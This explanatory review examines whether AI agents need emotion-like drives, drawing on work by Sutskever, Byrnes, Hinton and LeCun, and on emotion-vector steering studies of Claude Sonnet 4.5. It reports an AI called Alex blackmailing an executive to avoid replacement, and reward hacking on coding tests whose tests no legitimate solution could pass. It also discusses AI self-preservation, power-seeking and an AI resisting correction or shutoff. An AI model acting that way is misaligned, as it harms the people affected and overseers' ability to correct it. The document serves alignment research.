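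The criteria are deliberately independent of what an activity is about, so an engineer can add a new activity, such as a chat room, without deciding what it is worth. But if breaking into a hospital's computers were satisfying, challenging and boring in the same proportions as Go, the model would give the agent no reason to prefer Go. Gros offers the model as an illustration and has no test results. He suggests testing it on people by letting them divide their time among several tasks and comparing their choices with an earlier assessment of their character.

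### The argument that capable agents will need emotion

In a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ilya Sutskever made the best-known recent case for something like emotion in AI. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed all his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that the human value function is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution", and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

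Sutskever also used a value function to explain how people learn so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because they already have a sense of how well they are driving. He thinks this sense is very robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction.

Patel remarked that emotions are surprisingly useful for something so simple. Sutskever replied that complicated mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a wider range of situations. He said that people inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals and later evolved some more for social life. Because these emotions are simple, he argued, they still work in a world very different from the one in which they evolved.

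His own counterexample is hunger, which misleads people when food is abundant. Hunger is about as simple as a drive can be, so simplicity alone doesn't make a signal robust. Social emotions have held up better, though they may be less simple than they seem. Shame is easy to describe, but feeling it at the right moment requires working out what other people would think of an act. An office worker can be ashamed of an email, even though her ancestors had none, because she understands what her colleagues will think of it. Much of the robustness could come from that understanding. An engineer who copied the signal without it would get something much less reliable.

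The brain-damage case is also weak evidence for this argument. The man sounds like EVR, who kept some of his emotions and made his biggest decisions readily but badly. The damage to his frontal lobes could have impaired many other functions too. Even a patient who lost all emotion and nothing else would only show that the *human* brain relies on emotion. An artificial agent might not, just as aircraft don't need the wing muscles that birds need to fly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* instead treats the case as a sign of how robust evolution's designs can be, since the man lost his emotions and in many ways remained fine.

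Sutskever thought an AI might pick up the equivalent of emotion from its initial training on human text, though he didn't find that obvious. He also conceded that an agent without a value function can do anything an agent with one can, only more slowly.

In the basic method companies use to train AI models on long problems, the model takes thousands of steps, produces a solution and receives a score. It learns nothing until the score arrives. A value function lets it learn earlier. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 100,000 steps, and most attempts take a wrong turn the model could recognise after 1,000. By stopping there, the model could abandon a hundred bad attempts in the number of steps it takes to finish one.

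Learning a hundred times faster could decide whether an animal lives long enough to breed. An AI company can often make up for slow learning by running more attempts in parallel, so the evolutionary argument for emotion is weaker for an AI that practises on a computer than for a robot that breaks when it falls. But even without a value function, the AI still learns from a score, and someone or something has to decide what earns a high score.

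Gros argues that emotion will become more necessary as AI improves. An agent can't choose its goals by calculating the best course for its whole life, because forecasting a chaotic world further ahead requires exponentially more computing. Other agents make forecasting harder, since each is trying to predict the rest. Gros concludes that an agent can analyse its options by reasoning but can't settle on a long-term goal that way, and that emotional states have to determine how much each option counts. More intelligent agents have more options, so he expects an AI at or above human level to need a finer range of emotional states than people have.

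The first half of this argument is convincing, since no agent can calculate everything. But a learned value function already avoids the calculation. A chess program, for example, estimates how good a position is instead of searching to the end of the game. A growing number of options also doesn't require a growing number of emotions. In Pollock's account, people store values for separate features, and a few hundred features are enough to rank more situations than anyone could ever meet.

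### Do emotion-like signals help agents learn?

In 2008, Robert Marinier and John Laird ran one of the most direct tests of this question. They used Soar, a long-running software model of human thought, and based the agent's emotions on appraisal theory. As the agent moves through a maze, it appraises what it finds, including whether a direction leads towards the goal, whether it can go that way and whether it expected what it found. These appraisals make up its current emotion. Its mood is a running average of past emotions. In Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2008), the mood moves a tenth of the way towards the current emotion at every step and then fades by 1%. The agent's emotion and mood combine into a feeling.

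The intensity of the feeling then serves as the agent's reward. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) reports that this made learning significantly faster.

The comparison doesn't show that emotion was responsible. An agent rewarded only at the end of a maze may wander for a long time before it learns anything, whereas the agent with feelings got feedback throughout. Its appraisals also used an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the ordinary agent lacked. The estimate was useful but imperfect, since the agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall.

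Engineers can supply such hints without any emotion. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of the following form never changes which behaviour is best:

bonus = γ × score of the new situation − score of the old situation

The score can be almost anything. In a maze, it could be minus the number of squares to the exit. With γ at 1, the agent would then earn a bonus of 1 for each step closer and lose 1 for each step away. A fair test of Marinier and Laird's idea would compare their agent with one that received this bonus, based on the same estimate of distance. If their agent still learned faster, appraisal or mood would be contributing something that frequent reward doesn't.

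An earlier version of the agent better shows what emotion might add, because its feelings affect which goals it keeps. When a wall blocks its path and every other direction leads away from the goal, the agent sets itself a smaller goal, such as getting level with the far side of the wall. If it then feels that it is making no progress, it may give up, and the chance of this rises exponentially with the intensity of the bad feeling. A good mood softens the feeling caused by a single setback, while a bad mood intensifies it. Many AI systems of the time would have kept working on an impossible task until they ran out of resources. But Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could give up in this way without emotions, moods or feelings, which they consider merely a natural way to do it. A program that stops after fifty steps without progress would also abandon impossible tasks, though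 it would ignore how well things had gone before.

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) made a stronger comparison with agents that could not perceive everything relevant to their task. Agents with rewards based on emotional appraisals did better than standard agents rewarded only for reaching their goals, particularly when their perception was limited. This fits the result of Singh and colleagues, whose simulated bird did best with an added reward for novelty, although they didn't call novelty an emotion. In both cases the extra reward helped because the agent was limited in a particular way.

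In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet and colleagues (2022) used arousal to guide a game-playing agent built on Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising points in a game and returns to them to explore further. The agent explored better and scored higher when arousal influenced which points it returned to. This shows that arousal is a useful clue to where to explore. Exciting moments in a game tend to be ones where something important is at stake, and an agent could get the same clue from any other measure of what is at stake. The researchers therefore go too far when they say the result validates Damasio's hypothesis in the domain of games.

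In a 2015 experiment, Henry Williams and colleagues trained a robot's control system to adjust how it navigated in response to signals such as progress, pain and novelty. After the training, they examined two of its units and found that one responded to progress and control by speeding the robot up, while the other responded to pain and novelty by slowing it down. They named the units "happy" and "fear". Nobody had programmed the system to fear unfamiliar, painful places, but training a useful controller for a vulnerable robot produced something similar. This is better evidence for emotion-like mechanisms than an agent whose designer built them in, although two units with suggestive names are far from a human emotional system.

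*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) explores the idea that emotions reduce computation. It proposes an agent that stores an emotional label with each event it remembers. When a new situation resembles an old one, the agent retrieves the label, combines it with signals about its current needs, and uses the result to narrow down its options. A robot that once slipped on a wet ramp would hesitate at the next one without calculating its chance of falling. Borotschnig contrasts this approach with classical utility functions, which usually require the agent to predict and evaluate outcomes.

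The proposal is a thought experiment. It is similar to a learned value function, which also lets an agent judge a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones, without predicting what will happen. But the proposal labels situations with emotions such as *fear* or *joy*, while a value function gives only a number. These labels could help if a wet ramp and an angry customer were equally bad but called for different responses. Researchers could test this by replacing the labels with plain numbers and seeing whether the agent does worse.

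A more general weakness of this work is that researchers have usually tested their emotional agents in small worlds they designed themselves, and the design can favor the signal being tested. A signal called fear, for example, will look valuable in a world that the designer has filled with predators. Researchers have also seldom rerun one another's experiments.

### Capable agents without emotion modules

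As of the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies built most of these agents without an emotion module. They trained language models on human text and then rewarded them for good answers and completed tasks. In late 2025, Sutskever said that even value functions did not play a very prominent role in such training, though he expected that to change.

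An agent without built-in emotions does not have to end up like the man with the socks. During a long task, an agent has to decide which lead to follow, when to drop it and when the result is good enough. The success of current agents is strong evidence that software can make these choices without a designed equivalent of fear or satisfaction.

This is weaker evidence about goal evaluation, because the goal usually comes from outside the agent. A user asks for a program, and a test or grader determined during training what counted as a good one. Like the student in Shenhav's laboratory who has to judge which shape is larger, these agents never have to explain why the task is worth doing. Testing whether an agent can evaluate goals without emotion would require leaving it for months without instructions, then judging whether its priorities made sense.

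A model without an emotion module can still carry traces of human emotion. People's writing is full of judgments that came from their feelings, and a model that learns to predict the writing can learn the judgments too. Researchers have found emotion vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. A model might therefore rank outcomes sensibly only because people with emotions ranked them first. Human emotion would then have shaped the model's values, even if it played no part in how the model works.

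### Needing an evaluator and needing an emotion

Hume's point about reason also applies to machines. However well an agent predicts outcomes, it still needs a way to evaluate them. All four designs include a way to rank outcomes, and each ranking starts from something the agent didn't work out for itself, whether a utility rule, a reward, an intrinsic cost or a character.

LeCun concludes from this that agents of the kind he proposes will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Whether he is right depends mostly on how emotion is defined. If any forecast of a bad outcome counts as fear, then a chess program is afraid whenever it predicts a loss, and the claim that agents need emotion means only that they need an evaluator. The claim is interesting only if "emotion" means something narrower, such as a small set of built-in states that change the weight on many goals at once, as fear does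 in Tooby and Cosmides's account.

An agent doesn't strictly need emotion in that sense. Suppose a robot triples the weight on recharging whenever its battery is low. A designer could get the same behaviour from a fixed utility function that includes the battery level in its description of each outcome. This method works for any change of weights that depends on the agent's state, and it works even for Gros's agent if the utility function scores whole histories instead of single outcomes. So no pattern of choices could prove that an agent needs emotions.

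Emotion-like states can simplify how an agent evaluates outcomes by adjusting the weight it gives each need. A robot with ten needs, each either urgent or not, can face 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. A designer who wrote a separate list of utilities for every combination would need 1,024 lists. With adjustable weights, the designer needs one list of how well each outcome serves each need, plus ten weights that go up when the need is urgent. This greatly reduces what a designer has to specify by hand, and probably also what evolution has to encode in a genome. It may matter much less for a large neural network, which can learn a compact rule if its training covers enough combinations.

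Training can't cover every situation, though, so researchers could test Sutskever's claim about robustness in conditions that training left out. They could train two agents with the same information and equally frequent rewards, giving one a few built-in states that reweight its goals and leaving the other to learn to balance them itself. Both would then move to a world with new dangers and opportunities, without further rewards. If the agent with built-in states kept sensible priorities for longer, that would be a reason to build emotion-like states into agents that have to act far from their training. Repeating the comparison with increasingly large networks would show whether the advantage lasts or, as Singh and colleagues' work suggests, shrinks as the agents become less limited.

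## Should an AI be given human-like innate drives?

### Intelligence doesn't settle goals

An AI could become far better than people at predicting the world without coming to share their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives the example of a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, and cooks it. Its designers had given it no reason to treat the pet differently from a chicken.

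The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Sarma and Hay add that goals and abilities aren't completely independent, since an AI built to sort family photographs will need to recognise images rather than do algebra. Designers can try to build an AI that shares human goals, but they can't expect intelligence alone to produce them.

This assumes something like Hume's view of reason. If Kant was right that reason alone can produce a commitment to moral principles, a sufficiently intelligent agent might arrive at some of them whatever its original goals. The hypothesis about emotions makes that less likely. If people's values come from inherited emotional systems, an AI without those systems could learn to predict accurately how bereaved people behave and still give preventing grief a lower priority than saving electricity.

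Arguing with such an AI might not help. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines someone insisting that trousers must have an even number of belt loops. When asked why, the person says that otherwise the number would be odd. The listener understands the reason but doesn't care, and an AI might respond the same way to a description of human suffering.

### Where Byrnes thinks values come from

In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain proposes thoughts and another assigns each one a valence. Suppose a woman thinks of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in her mind and she probably gets up and opens the window. If it has negative valence, her brain drops it and tries another. The introduction to his *Valence series* compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction.

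Byrnes uses "valence" to mean motivational pull, which is much closer to wanting than to liking. A cold man may get no pleasure from climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, but the thought of fetching it still has positive valence. Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do what has positive valence, so that part of the model doesn't support the hypothesis. His claim about where valence comes from is more substantial and could turn out to be wrong.

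*Valence & Normativity* traces all valence back to innate drives, which it locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These drives mark pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and perhaps hundreds of other things as one or the other. The brain then learns to treat whatever comes before these things as good or bad too. The paper distinguishes the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence from the actual valence. The guess usually stands, but an innate drive can override it.

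In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes suggests that the guess is roughly a sum over the parts of a thought, and that overrides explain many of the apparent exceptions. Say a man's brain has learned a value of −3 for his rival and −1 for losing. The thought "my rival lost" should come to −4, yet it delights him. On Byrnes's account, a social drive has stepped in and set the valence to, say, +5. An AI with the same learned values and no such drive would stay at −4. (In this case the AI is arguably the better for it.)

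Byrnes also distinguishes drives from goals. "Get out of debt" is a goal made of learned concepts, whereas a drive is a small inherited mechanism that sends a signal in certain conditions. An engineer who writes an AI's drives therefore writes only the signals from which it will learn its goals. Even people with the same drives have them in different strengths, and Byrnes suspects that many would still disagree about morality after unlimited reflection. So human-like drives could produce quite a range of AIs.

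### Borrowing the kinder instincts

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two paths forward*, Byrnes discusses a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the brain does, not today's language models. Its programmers could give it any reward function, and Byrnes describes two approaches. The programmers could decide what the AI should be trying to do and reward exactly that, or they could give it something like human social instincts and let it develop its own goals.

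Raising the AI in a loving family wouldn't be enough. Byrnes points out that treating a sociopath kindly doesn't make the sociopath kind, because the intrinsic motivation is missing. The two people who grew up antisocial after frontal injuries in infancy may fit this view.

Byrnes has proposed that a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he splits its effects into four kinds of reward:

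| | From a friend | From an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels in general | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
| How the other person feels about you | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

Sympathy Reward by itself would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. People who enjoy their friends' approval start to imagine how they would look to others, and come to take pride in being honest or considerate even when nobody is watching. An AI with that kind of pride might refrain from drugging people because it doesn't want to be the sort of AI that would.

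Byrnes's fullest account so far, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), asks how to get an AI to take pride in the right things. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires are connoisseurs. Or he may love wine first, then come to admire others who love it and become proud to be one of them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI, because an AI rewarded by someone's approval will learn to *seem* honest more easily than to be honest. He prefers to start from a strong dislike of confusion, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding the truth and telling people about it.

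The result would be an argumentative, truth-loving AI that leaves decisions to people but advises them on how to survive the arrival of more dangerous AIs. Byrnes expects the plan to fail, but he favours it because the alternatives he can think of look worse.

### Starting from what mammals share

Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems. An AI could start with those values, apply its own cognition to them, and learn much of the rest from books, films and the news. They hope this simpler starting point would let the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

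They also suggest that cultures disagree less than it appears. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant suits both. A very capable AI might find similar solutions to some larger conflicts. But shared values can also cause conflict, as when two families fight over the last place in a lifeboat.

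Mammalian values could serve as the AI's first rough model of what people want or as the AI's own motivations, and the proposal doesn't distinguish between the two. A model of people should include all seven systems, even RAGE, because people get angry. But it would be reckless to make RAGE one of the AI's own motivations.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the idea famous by reducing it to one drive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He concluded that AI companies should give their systems maternal instincts, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should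 imbue AI models*.

Yann LeCun replied that Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He would hardwire two main guardrails into an AI, submission to humans and empathy, along with many smaller ones such as not running people over, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. But the two men agree less than LeCun's reply implies, because Hinton had argued in the same talk that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* notes. Maternal care also differs from submission, since a mother responds to her baby's cries without taking orders from it.

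Hinton was still developing the idea in 2026, when he said in Toronto that AIs should care more about people than about themselves and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). A critical column on TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because nobody can fire their mother. But people would also be unable to fire an AI mother that had turned out badly.

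HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports that Hinton has also compared making an AI good to raising a child, and asked whether parents would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. If Byrnes is right about the loving family, better training text will help only an AI that already has some drive to care.

Critics have questioned whether mothers have a maternal instinct. Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025) reports the argument that new mothers' experiences vary widely and that bonding is often learned over time. Hinton can accept much of this, and he has said that social pressure also makes mothers look after their children. An inherited drive can still need experience to take effect. Rats, for example, have to learn which drinks relieve their thirst. If maternal instinct works the same way, an AI given that drive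 would also need the right experience of people, and nobody knows what that experience would be.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie takes this to mean that machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how they behave once their incentives change. For safety, though, a simulation that never failed would be enough. Real caring doesn't guarantee good behavior either. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, written by a father who sees parental love as evolution's solution to a similar problem, acknowledges that countless parents neglect or abuse their children.

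### Can anyone write the code?

The obvious place for social drives in LeCun's architecture is the intrinsic cost, a hardwired measure of the agent's discomfort. His paper suggests that an AI could feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, but it doesn't explain how to program this. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes tries to fill in the missing steps and finds that they lead to a bad outcome.

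He supposes that people watch video from a robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze it, and install it as the robot's social drive. If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, and they thanked it deliriously, the drive might give this a perfect score, because the robot would have company, joy and praise and would see no pain.

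The frozen network can be wrong about scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic, which predicts future discomfort, can be wrong about plans unlike any the robot has tried. A capable agent makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, and errors in its favour produce very high scores. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people until a strange visual texture produces an extremely high score. The AI would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching off the film.

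The other drives on LeCun's list could cause trouble too. An AI that dislikes running low on power has a reason to secure its own supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. A curious AI has a reason not to depend on people for things to explore. Humans have such drives as well, but most also have social drives that restrain these.

The best reply to the objection is that some mechanism in the brain makes most people care about others, so such a mechanism must be possible. Byrnes agrees, and thinks the problem can be solved but hasn't been yet. But he calls his own account of the human mechanism a sketch, and engineers could build a powerful AI long before anyone finishes that account.

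The AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that empathy may arise without being designed, because a system that learns what is good for itself might automatically respond the same way to similar situations involving others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. The pleasure people take in an enemy's defeat supports his view, since they can recognise that the enemy is suffering without suffering themselves.

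Engineers may not need to copy human drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations can be quite alien as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever it has a chance to go rogue. That is an easier target than recreating compassion, but engineers would still have to predict what the AI will do in dangerous situations they can't safely test. The essay also concedes that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other motivations permit.

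### Cruelty, status and favouritism

Even a perfect copy of human drives would include some that nobody should want in a powerful machine. Byrnes names bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. He would remove spite by permanently setting the AI to treat everyone as a friend, so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward are never triggered. He argues that the AI could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would be enough to motivate it. He is less sure that it would understand spiteful people, since in his model people understand an emotion by briefly simulating it. The AI might therefore need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

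Status-seeking is harder to remove because, in Byrnes's account, it comes from Approval Reward, which also produces pride and respect for social norms. An immensely powerful AI that wanted admiration might get it by altering people's brains. But weakening Approval Reward isn't a safe fix. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy largely to weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward, and adds that some sociopaths still seek dominance, which he thinks comes from another drive.

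A mother cares far more about her own baby than about a stranger's, but Hinton's plan requires an AI that treats all of humanity as its baby. Byrnes thinks people recognise who deserves sympathy partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, which learning then extends or narrows. An AI that applied sympathy too narrowly could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, and one that applied it too broadly might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

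Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to care about people specifically and let animals benefit from people's concern for them. He observes that people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. But it often does require sacrifice, so tuning the AI this way would deliberately give it a human bias.

### The same drive in a different mind

Human instincts have always operated in a human body and culture, at human speed, and among people of roughly comparable power. Byrnes worries that the last condition may be essential. He is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a superintelligent AI could be certain that nobody would catch it.

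Byrnes answers himself by examining his own motives. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but openly disagreeing with people hardly bothers him, though he knows it annoys them. So he seems to be protecting his image of himself as honest, not avoiding anger. People also try to live up to observers who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of set-up. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists mostly of his own introspection and a few leaders who ruled for decades without becoming cruel.

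The balance between drives could shift as well. Byrnes argues that extremely strong sympathy would lead to drugging everyone, while extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. A toy calculation shows a difficulty. Let

value of a plan = s × how happy people would be + how well the plan fits the AI's self-image

where s is the strength of sympathy.

| Plan | Happiness | Fit with self-image | Value when s = 1 |
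|---|---|---|---|
| Let people live as they choose | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Drug everyone | 10 | −16 | −6 |
| Rebuild everyone's brain for extreme pleasure | 100 | −16 | 84 |

If the AI can carry out only the first two plans, it leaves people alone as long as s is below 4. Once it learns how to rebuild brains, s has to be below about 0.21 for it to leave them alone. A setting that looked safe throughout testing would then become disastrous, even though the drives had not changed. A designer could make the third plan fit much worse with the AI's self-image, but only after thinking of that plan, or after finding a kind of pride that would lead the AI to reject such plans without the designer having to anticipate them.

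### Drives that an agent can edit

An AI that can rewrite its own code could delete a drive it finds inconvenient. LeCun proposes making the drives immutable. But this wouldn't stop an AI from satisfying its social drive with doctored films, or from building a successor that lacks the drive.

Hinton would rather make the AI want to keep its maternal instinct. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he wants designers to build AIs with the same attitude. In Las Vegas, he had claimed only that most AIs with a maternal instinct would keep it. He expects the ones that do to protect people from the AIs that go wrong.

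His reasoning is partly right, because an agent deciding whether to change its drives has to judge the change by its current values. But people don't approve of all their drives. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting cigarettes, and who would presumably delete the craving if he could. Many depressed people would instead restore their lost interests. Whether an AI kept its maternal drive would therefore depend on whether it approved of that drive, given its other motives. An AI that was proud of being caring would protect the drive, but one that mainly wanted to explore the universe might see it as a distraction.

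Byrnes believes his proposals, if they work at all, would keep working after an AI modifies itself, though he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully. He is also torn over whether an AI's values *should* stay fixed. Locking in a conviction such as "torture is bad" would prevent moral growth and might leave the AI brittle as its understanding of the world changes. But if its values can change, nobody can predict what it will eventually want. He leans towards leaving the values open to change, as human societies do, and trusting the AI to look ahead and preserve what matters to it.

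That trust is reasonable only if the drives are right from the start. A devoted AI mother with a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for her children would resist any attempt to correct her, for their sake.

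## Do emotion concepts affect what language models prefer?

Language models have no inherited drives, but in the first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to write by predicting human text, much of which depends on what people feel. For example, knowing whether the writer of a complaint letter is furious or only disappointed helps in predicting how the letter will continue. Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text in the voice of almost any character.

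Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he plays the part. If the comparison is right, emotion concepts could influence an assistant's choices even though nobody designed them to. Sutskever had tentatively suggested something similar.

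### Finding the vectors

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's activity on a token is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. In outline:

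emotion vector = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity on stories about all the emotions

They also removed the directions along which the model's activity varied most in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. The vectors are also arranged much like human emotions. The direction along which they differ most correlates with people's ratings of valence (0.81), and another correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple analysis of the emotion words alone might give a similar result. These findings suggest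 that the vectors carry emotional meaning, but they don't show that the vectors affect what the model does.

### Ranking 64 activities

To measure preferences, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, some pleasant, some dull and some harmful, and asked the model which of two it would prefer. "Prefer" here means only that the model picks one option over another. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions.

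They turned the answers into Elo scores, a system invented to rank chess players. An activity gains points when the model chooses it over another, and gains more if the other has a high score. On the usual scale:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

| Activity | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty or a possible mistake | 2885 |
| Being trusted with something important to someone | 2465 |
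| Formatting data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 |
| Working on something boring | 1159 |
| Helping to defraud elderly people of their savings | 583 |

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured each vector's activation on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. In general, vectors for more pleasant emotions correlated more positively with preference.

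Like correlations between feeling and choice in people, these correlations do not establish causation. The model might evaluate an activity by some other process, and the emotion vectors might only reflect the result.

### Adding an emotion to an option

Researchers can test this by activation steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it is running:

new activity = old activity + strength × typical size of the activity × emotion vector

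Sofroniew and colleagues divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added one vector at a time to the words describing activities in the first group, at a strength of 0.5, which means the vector was half as large as the model's typical internal activity. They left the second group unchanged and asked all the questions again.

Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal scores and only one was steered, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with preference beforehand also moved the scores more when added (r = 0.85).

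So the intervention changed the ranking, but not drastically. A rise of 212 points would lift formatting data past six other activities, including tedious data entry, but the same rise would still leave defrauding elderly people below every harmless activity on the list.

General disturbance can't easily explain the result, because pleasant and unpleasant vectors moved the scores in opposite directions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) checked for this more directly in models that process images. It found that adding an emotion vector made a model more likely to name the matching emotion, while random vectors of the same size had little selective effect. The study did not test preferences.

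In Sonnet 4.5, steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers, although the emotion signal correlated with preferences about as strongly in other layers. In those other layers, the signal may only reflect value, as some theories say feelings do in people.

The researchers attached the emotion to one option instead of inducing a mood before the choice. In that respect, their experiment comes closer than most mood experiments on people to studying integral emotion, which arises from the choice itself.

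### Did the options stay the same?

Fear can make a woman reject a business because she cares more about security or because she now expects the business to fail. A change in a model's preferences after steering is similarly ambiguous, since steering might change how the model interprets an activity as well as how much it values the activity.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked by asking the steered model to describe some of the activities. Steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Steered with "hostile" at 0.5 and asked to describe explaining science, it wrote a string of insults that didn't mention science.

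The preference test used a steering strength of 0.5, so part of the change in ranking may have come from the model losing track of what it was choosing. Choosing an option because of a misunderstanding doesn't show a change in preference. Experimenters could reduce the problem by using weaker steering and asking factual questions about each option, such as who would lose money, to check that the model still understood it.

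### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The preference test measured only what the model would choose. Sofroniew's team also steered the model in simulations where it could act. In one, it played Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

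Another set of simulations measured reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no legitimate solution could pass them all. In one task, the program had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The lists in the tests happened to rise in equal steps, so the model could pass with a shortcut that would give wrong answers for many other lists.

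| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same change to the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. These strengths were at most a fifth of the one used in the preference test, so the model was less likely to have lost track of the situation.

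Pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but with a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail.

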